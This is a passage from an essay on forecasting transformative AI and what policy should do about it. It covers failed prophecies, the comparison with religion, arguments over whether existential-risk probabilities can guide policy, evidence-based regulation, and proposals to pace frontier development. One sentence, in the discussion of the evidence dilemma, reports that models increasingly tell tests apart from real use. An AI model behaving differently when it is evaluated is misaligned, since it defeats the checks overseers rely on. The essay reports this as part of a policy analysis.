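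The researchers also helped cause the events they reported. Martin believed that Riecken had a special spiritual status, and he encouraged this belief. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. She wrote the message about the light only after he returned and announced that his doubts had gone.

Dawson (1999), in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, reviewed three decades of studies published after Festinger's book and concluded that many groups survive a failed prophecy. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, replies that groups that still exist are easier to study, and that even among the published cases the most common outcome is the end of the group. Of the five groups that an earlier review listed as survivors, Kelly found that two had broken up immediately, one had lost a great many members, and the fate of another was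 impossible to verify. Both challenges come from one scholar, and others may defend the older view. For now, though, it isn't safe to assume that believers normally become more committed when a prophecy fails.

This affects proponents as well as their critics. The forum discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* points out that Yudkowsky relied on the study in an essay about how groups become more extreme after a failure because the doubters leave first. It also notes that Festinger and his colleagues had made a dramatic prediction of their own, and that events did not go as they expected. If Kelly is right, they published the book despite this.

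A better comparison is between how people change their dates. Jehovah's Witnesses have attached great importance to 1914, 1918, 1925 and 1975. *How Prophecy Succeeds*, a study of their beliefs, argues that their dates changed mainly because they reinterpreted the chronology in the same biblical text, more than because predictions had failed. An AI forecaster who revises a date should be able to point to something that has happened since the previous forecast.

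The AI Futures Project provides a good test of the comparison because it publishes its revisions. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, treated 2027 as a central estimate for AI that takes over AI research. Kokotajlo, who leads the group, later wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports that the new dates were the early 2030s for autonomous AI research and about 2034 for superintelligence. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an AI whose developer would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. By November, according to Wennerberg, the group expected AI to match an AI company's own researchers in 2027.

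These dates refer to different milestones, so they do not form a single series. Still, the group has moved its expectations both later and earlier, whereas someone rescuing a failed prophecy would only need to postpone it. The group also published a grading of the scenario's predictions for 2025. AI researchers as a whole have moved their dates closer in recent surveys, which would not help protect a prophecy either. This does not make the new dates accurate, since a forecaster who follows every change of mood in the industry would also move in both directions, and the most important dates have yet to pass.

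In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come in the mid-2040s, and he still expects it then, although the evidence about AI has changed enormously since. He may be right, but if twenty years of new evidence haven't changed his date, either it was an extraordinarily good guess or it never depended much on the evidence.

### The same charge against optimists and sceptics

Critics usually compare people who fear AI to religious believers, but the comparison fits at least as well for people who expect AI to solve everything. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, first read Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036 as an economic forecast, then decided it was a religious vision of an ideal future, like the Bible's promise that people will beat their swords into ploughshares. According to Religion News Service, the writer Adam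 Becker thinks people who predict destruction by superintelligence serve the same interests as those who think it will solve all our problems. If the hopes and the fears resemble religious belief in the same way, the comparison can't help anyone choose between them.

Calmer confidence in progress can also become a matter of faith. Barnett and colleagues expect people to make AI safe as they did cars and aeroplanes, by using successive versions and correcting the faults. This argument from past cases is reasonable as long as they would count some failures as evidence against it. If they treated every incident as further proof that people learn from incidents, their own complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares would apply to them too.

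Scepticism about AI can also have religious origins. When Alan Turing asked in 1950 whether machines could think, the first objection he discussed was that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has not given to machines. The idea that no machine can match human thought may owe something to that tradition, even among people who no longer believe in souls. But proponents of transformative AI would be wrong to dismiss Newport's argument because of its possible religious origins, since it rests on technical obstacles and does not depend on any belief about souls.

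Some sceptics are better criticised for their method. The claim that a machine will never do a certain thing can't be confirmed at any date, and a sceptic can protect it from refutation by deciding that whatever a machine has just done doesn't count. Brooks's predictions are much easier to check because they have dates and are scored every year. A sceptic who won't look at the evidence because the prediction sounds like religion makes a different mistake, since the same rule would have dismissed Soddy's warning about atomic weapons.

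### How a familiar story distorts a forecast

The comparison with religion is most useful as a warning about how people frame predictions and why they find them convincing. Briggs later came to a similar view. In a comment under his essay, he still considered messianic claims about AI very likely wrong, but suggested that people from cultures shaped by Christianity may simply use such language to express their hopes and fears about AI. He did not think this justified complacency.

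One of his readers thought the story might obscure a more plausible version of the danger. Some researchers expect many AI systems to spread through the economy and gradually make people less important to it, rather than a single superintelligence with a will of its own. That account is complicated and has no villain, so it is harder to remember and pass on. If people hear mostly about a godlike or devilish AI, they may prepare for the wrong problem, or reject the whole subject because that version sounds absurd.

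One way to test a prediction about AI is to restate it without the godlike being, the day of judgement and the choice between heaven and extinction, and see what claim remains. A forecast that AI will complete month-long programming tasks by 2028 is unchanged. Little remains of Musk's prediction that money will stop mattering, because it does not say what people would use instead or how we could tell that money no longer mattered.

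The retelling also includes the outcomes that the story leaves out. Someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance and something like paradise a 10 per cent chance is leaving 80 per cent for other outcomes, such as a long and uneven change in which some people gain a great deal and others lose their work, or no transformation at all.

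## Acting on forecasts that cannot yet be checked

A sceptic with good reasons to disbelieve a forecast needs separate reasons for not acting on it. Most homeowners don't expect a fire this year, but they still buy insurance. Similarly, someone who gives extinction from AI a 0.1 per cent chance may support a law meant to prevent it if the law is cheap, and someone who gives it a 10 per cent chance may oppose the same law because it might not work or might cost too much.

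### The case against using risk probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on any of the published estimates of this risk. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

An inductive estimate, such as a car insurer's, relies on a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI has no usable reference class. They say animal extinctions and past industrial accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

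A deductive estimate relies on a trusted model of how something works. Scientists have such a model for asteroids, which is rare among existential risks. They can extrapolate how often large impacts occur from thousands of observed small ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Estimates of how much computation AGI would need, such as Cotra's, have no bearing on whether people would lose control of it.

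That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's judgement. A sceptic can accept these only by trusting the forecaster's record, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave and found ordinary speculation, such as the idea that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

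Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that a government owes people a justification for restricting them, and should not limit their freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Banning companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, for example, would impose a definite loss to prevent a speculative one. They do not object to such forecasts as research, and they think forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects can help policymakers.

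This principle is attractive, but it protects only the people a rule would restrict. The government also has obligations to the people AI might harm, and they could reasonably reject the belief that the risk is negligible.

### Two forecasters and a hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor add that even an excellent record on other questions would not show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. In each set, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is clearly better, but they would have to make an enormous number of forecasts for their scores to have a 95 per cent chance of showing it.

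The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. F and G differ only on events whose true probability is below G's floor, *ε*, which is 0.01. These make up a share *ε* of all events. F's average advantage on them is also of the order of *ε*, so F's advantage over the whole set is of the order of *ε*². Meanwhile luck moves each score by a few tenths of a point, and its effect on the average of *N* scores shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*N*. For F's advantage to stand out, 1/√*N* must be about as small as *ε*², which gives

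$$N \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^4} = \frac{1}{0.01^4} = 100{,}000{,}000$$

With the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, F's advantage is smaller still and the number rises to about a trillion.

These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred concerns a rare event. If both instead answered the same 1,000 questions, all about events with true probabilities below 1 per cent, F would outscore G more than nine times in ten. G's forecasts would imply that ten of the events will happen, but on average only five would. A well-designed test could therefore identify people who habitually exaggerate small risks. But it could not show who is right about AI, since someone good at estimating the chance of a rare storm may have no special insight into extinction.

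Scoring can also encourage forecasters to exaggerate probabilities. A forecaster who gives zero to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, while one who gives 1 per cent to an event that never happens loses almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that unsure forecasters therefore choose the high end of their range.

### Uncertainty in both directions

Defenders of these forecasts reply that everyone makes claims about the future, and that people who call a risk "negligible" are also estimating a probability, without stating the number. They also point out that forecasts of unusual events have been useful. In December 2021 forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 per cent. They raised it to 45 per cent by late January and to 70 per cent on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article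 arguing that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This offers only modest support for forecasts of extinction, because it is one success, on a question where forecasters could follow the news from week to week and soon learn the answer.

People can also use probabilities to find out what would change their minds. Suppose one person gives a one in a million chance to extinction from AI and a 1 per cent chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack shutting down the American power grid for a day. Another gives extinction 10 per cent and the attack 80 per cent. By Bayes' rule, learning that an event has happened can multiply another probability by at most one divided by the probability previously given to the event. The attack could therefore raise the first person's estimate of extinction up to a hundredfold, but the second person's by no more than a quarter. They can work this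 out before any attack, even if neither can justify their starting figure.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected more directly that their recommendation also relies on an estimate, because they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify restrictions, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this by putting the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom, which may be a good rule for legislators but does not reduce the risk.

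The economist Tyler Cowen takes a more sweeping position in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), where he recommends "radical agnosticism". He argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press would do, so nobody can foresee the effects of AI, and that every specific scenario, including extinction, is a distant possibility. Cowen supports work on making AI safe, and has funded some, but thinks society should "take the plunge" and go ahead with AI.

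Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accuses Cowen, whose blog is Marginal Revolution (MR), of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, everything will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers seeing a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but that would hardly be a reason to relax. Listing 99 harmless things the aliens might want and giving each the same probability as an attack would not make the danger small either, since by that method we could shrink it further just by thinking of more harmless things.

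Alexander is right that ignorance can't justify a low probability, but it can't justify a high one either. His rule that total uncertainty means 50 per cent has the same fault as counting scenarios, since extinction, paradise and a modest boost to the economy can't all have a 50 per cent chance. A better description, from a comment under *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI*, is that uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

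Alexander largely passes over one of Cowen's arguments. Cowen says the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so people can't keep things as they are and should at least get the benefits of AI. This is an argument about what to do, and it could be right even if the risk is considerable. But it also depends on Cowen's view that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, which is the kind of forecast he says nobody can make.

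### When a measure is worth its cost

Whether a disputed probability matters depends on the measure under discussion. Suppose a measure costs *c*, a catastrophe would cost *L*, and the measure removes a share *f* of the risk. If the probability of catastrophe without the measure is *p*, the measure is worth its cost when

$$p > \frac{c}{fL}$$

If the measure costs 1, the catastrophe costs 1,000 and the measure removes a tenth of the risk, the threshold is 1/(0.1 × 1,000), or 1 per cent. The table compares this measure with a cheaper one that costs 0.01, removes a fiftieth of the risk and has a threshold of 0.05 per cent. The probabilities in the table are medians from the tournament and from the later study of worried and sceptical forecasters.

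| Probability of catastrophe | Average loss prevented by the measure costing 1 | Average loss prevented by the measure costing 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (sceptics) | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 0.38 | 0.076 |
| 3% (AI experts) | 3 | 0.6 |
| 20% (worried forecasters) | 20 | 4 |

The expensive measure is worthwhile on the experts' figure but not on the superforecasters', so the case for adopting it depends on which group is right. The cheap measure is worthwhile on every estimate in the table, though not if the risk is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

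The other numbers can be just as uncertain as *p*. If the expensive measure turns out to remove a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, its threshold rises from 1 to 10 per cent. If restrictions increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, then *f* is negative and no value of *p* can justify them. The higher *p* is, the more harm they can be expected to do. A government can decide little from a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe alone, which is why Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to estimate how each policy would change the outcome.

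Some people count all the lives that extinction would prevent in the distant future, which makes *L* so large that almost any measure passes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager. Sceptics who expect AI to do very little can't, in turn, assign a large *c* to a year's delay, because the main harm from slowing AI down is the loss of its benefits.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments can also wait and learn more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves from month to month, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and major laws take years. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

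The threshold example can also show when waiting is better. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 3 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Adopting the expensive measure today prevents an average loss of 1.55 at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 0.55. If the government instead waits a year, learns which figure is right and acts only if it is 3 per cent, its average gain is half of 3 − 1, or 1, as long as the delay does no harm. If the delay destroys half the measure's benefit, the average gain falls to half of 1.5 − 1, or 0.25, and acting today is better. The two choices are equally good if the delay destroys 30 per cent of the benefit.

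This calculation assumes that waiting a year will produce the evidence, but it may not. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers keep much of what they know about their models private, that tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in real use, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a lack of evidence is a reason to pass certain laws. It distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban but not a label, because the label supplies information. The paper's 15 proposals include registering the most advanced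 models with the government, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

Casper and colleagues add that without such requirements, a company has a reason not to look for dangers or write them down, since a court may later use its documents against it. They accept that their proposals would burden developers somewhat but consider the burden light, partly because leading developers have already promised to do much of the work. That is less reassuring for a small developer that has made no such promises. Critics also fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded legislators, which they see as a proper use of evidence.

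### What earlier regulation can teach

Casper and colleagues also warn that industries have often demanded more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence, and climate change sceptics later made similar appeals. Five of the 17 people who signed a 2024 article calling for "science- and evidence-based AI policy" had ties to AI or technology companies that the article did not disclose.

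Governor Gavin Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in September 2024, the month he vetoed a bill on AI safety, saying that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues answer that evidence includes modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison, as well as harms already observed. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*, they cite tobacco, climate change and the early internet as reasons to act early. *California Reframes AI Regulations* reports that they also argue that using many kinds of evidence makes it harder for an industry to misrepresent the data, as oil and tobacco interests did.

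Tobacco is a better precedent for distrusting companies than for acting on a prediction. By 1965 researchers had studied large numbers of people who had died from smoking, so the industry was disputing existing evidence. Action to protect the ozone layer is a closer precedent for AI. Two chemists predicted in 1974 that gases used in spray cans would damage the ozone layer, and the United States banned most such sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. But the chemists could test much of their theory in a laboratory, which nobody can yet do for a theory of how superintelligence would behave.

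Some precautions have also proved needless, though people who want early regulation seldom mention them. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a rare form of paralysis. Together, these cases show that haste and delay can both do harm, but not which is the greater danger with AI.

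They do favour collecting information early, and people who disagree about extinction have moved closer together on this point. Bommasani was the lead author, and Narayanan a co-author, of the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise. A year later Bommasani and colleagues recommended much of what Casper and colleagues want, including outside assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports. California has since made developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

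### Scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues suggest treating forecasts of AGI as military planners treat a possible attack on Taiwan. Planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would matter a great deal. Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as government experts who can evaluate AI systems. They say costlier plans should have triggers, observable events that would make a government reconsider. Their examples include AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks and the automation of more than half of AI research.

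Triggers can make an expensive measure acceptable to people who disagree about the future. Suppose the measure that costs 1 would take effect only if AI reached a certain ability, and a sceptic gives this a 5 per cent chance. The sceptic's expected cost falls to 0.05, plus the cost of watching for the trigger. The chance of catastrophe needed to justify the measure falls from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent, as long as no catastrophe can come before the trigger and the measure still works when adopted that late.

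But a trigger has to be precise, or people will argue about whether AI has reached it. If its recent pace continues, METR's time horizon, which is measured at a 50% success rate, will reach two 40-hour weeks in about May 2027, but a government might reasonably want to wait until AI succeeds at such tasks more often. The trigger for AI research is even vaguer. OpenAI could be very close to it or far from it, depending on whether one counts the short tasks its agents complete or the main ideas, which still come mostly from people.

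Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but none changed policy much by itself. They prefer triggers that start a review, because the right response will depend on circumstances that nobody can foresee. The drawback is that a government under pressure can review the evidence and do nothing.

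Some AI companies have made firmer promises. Twelve published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of these commit the company to specific actions if a model gains specific abilities. Anthropic, for example, would add security and monitoring if a model could give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. Several companies applied extra safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues caution that outsiders can check little of this, and that companies have kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have developers pause together when tests reveal dangerous abilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that a company should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous abilities.

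### Proposals to pace AI development

In 2026 some AI companies began asking for a way to slow down. In June Anthropic proposed a worldwide agreement to slow or temporarily pause the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after the break-in at Hugging Face, Altman said developers might have to pace their work so that society had time to protect itself.

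At the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes its request that the American government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the statement asks for the ability to brake, not for a pause, and that its signatories disagree with one another.

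Building the ability to slow AI development is much like the cheap measure in the table. It would cost far less than an actual slowdown, and someone who gives catastrophe a chance of well under 1 per cent could still support it. An actual slowdown would need better evidence to justify it.

Other proposals go further. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws asked companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for laws that would let the government block risky training and would require companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

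Competition is the main obstacle to all of these. Axios compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, even though all would do better if everyone cooperated. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals and may barely delay the technology. Countries face the same problem. Cowen argued in 2023 that if America waited, it would get a more Chinese version of the problem, and that no international agreement was possible. This is a strong objection to slowing down alone, but a weaker one to the July statement, which calls for tools that would let countries check whether others were keeping an agreement.

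Cowen also objects that delay would postpone immense benefits, including help with other existential risks. Sarma and colleagues add that badly designed rules may favour large companies over start-ups and prevent research whose value nobody will ever be able to measure. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The companies' interest in the rules is a good reason for someone else to write them and check compliance.

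The most demanding proposal came a year earlier. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes an open letter with more than 50,000 signatures that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. This reverses deBoer's demand for proof, because developers would have to show that superintelligence is safe before building it. Taken literally, either demand would decide the question in favor of whoever made it. The ban would in effect be permanent unless its supporters said which tests, on AI systems that people can still control, would be enough to lift it.
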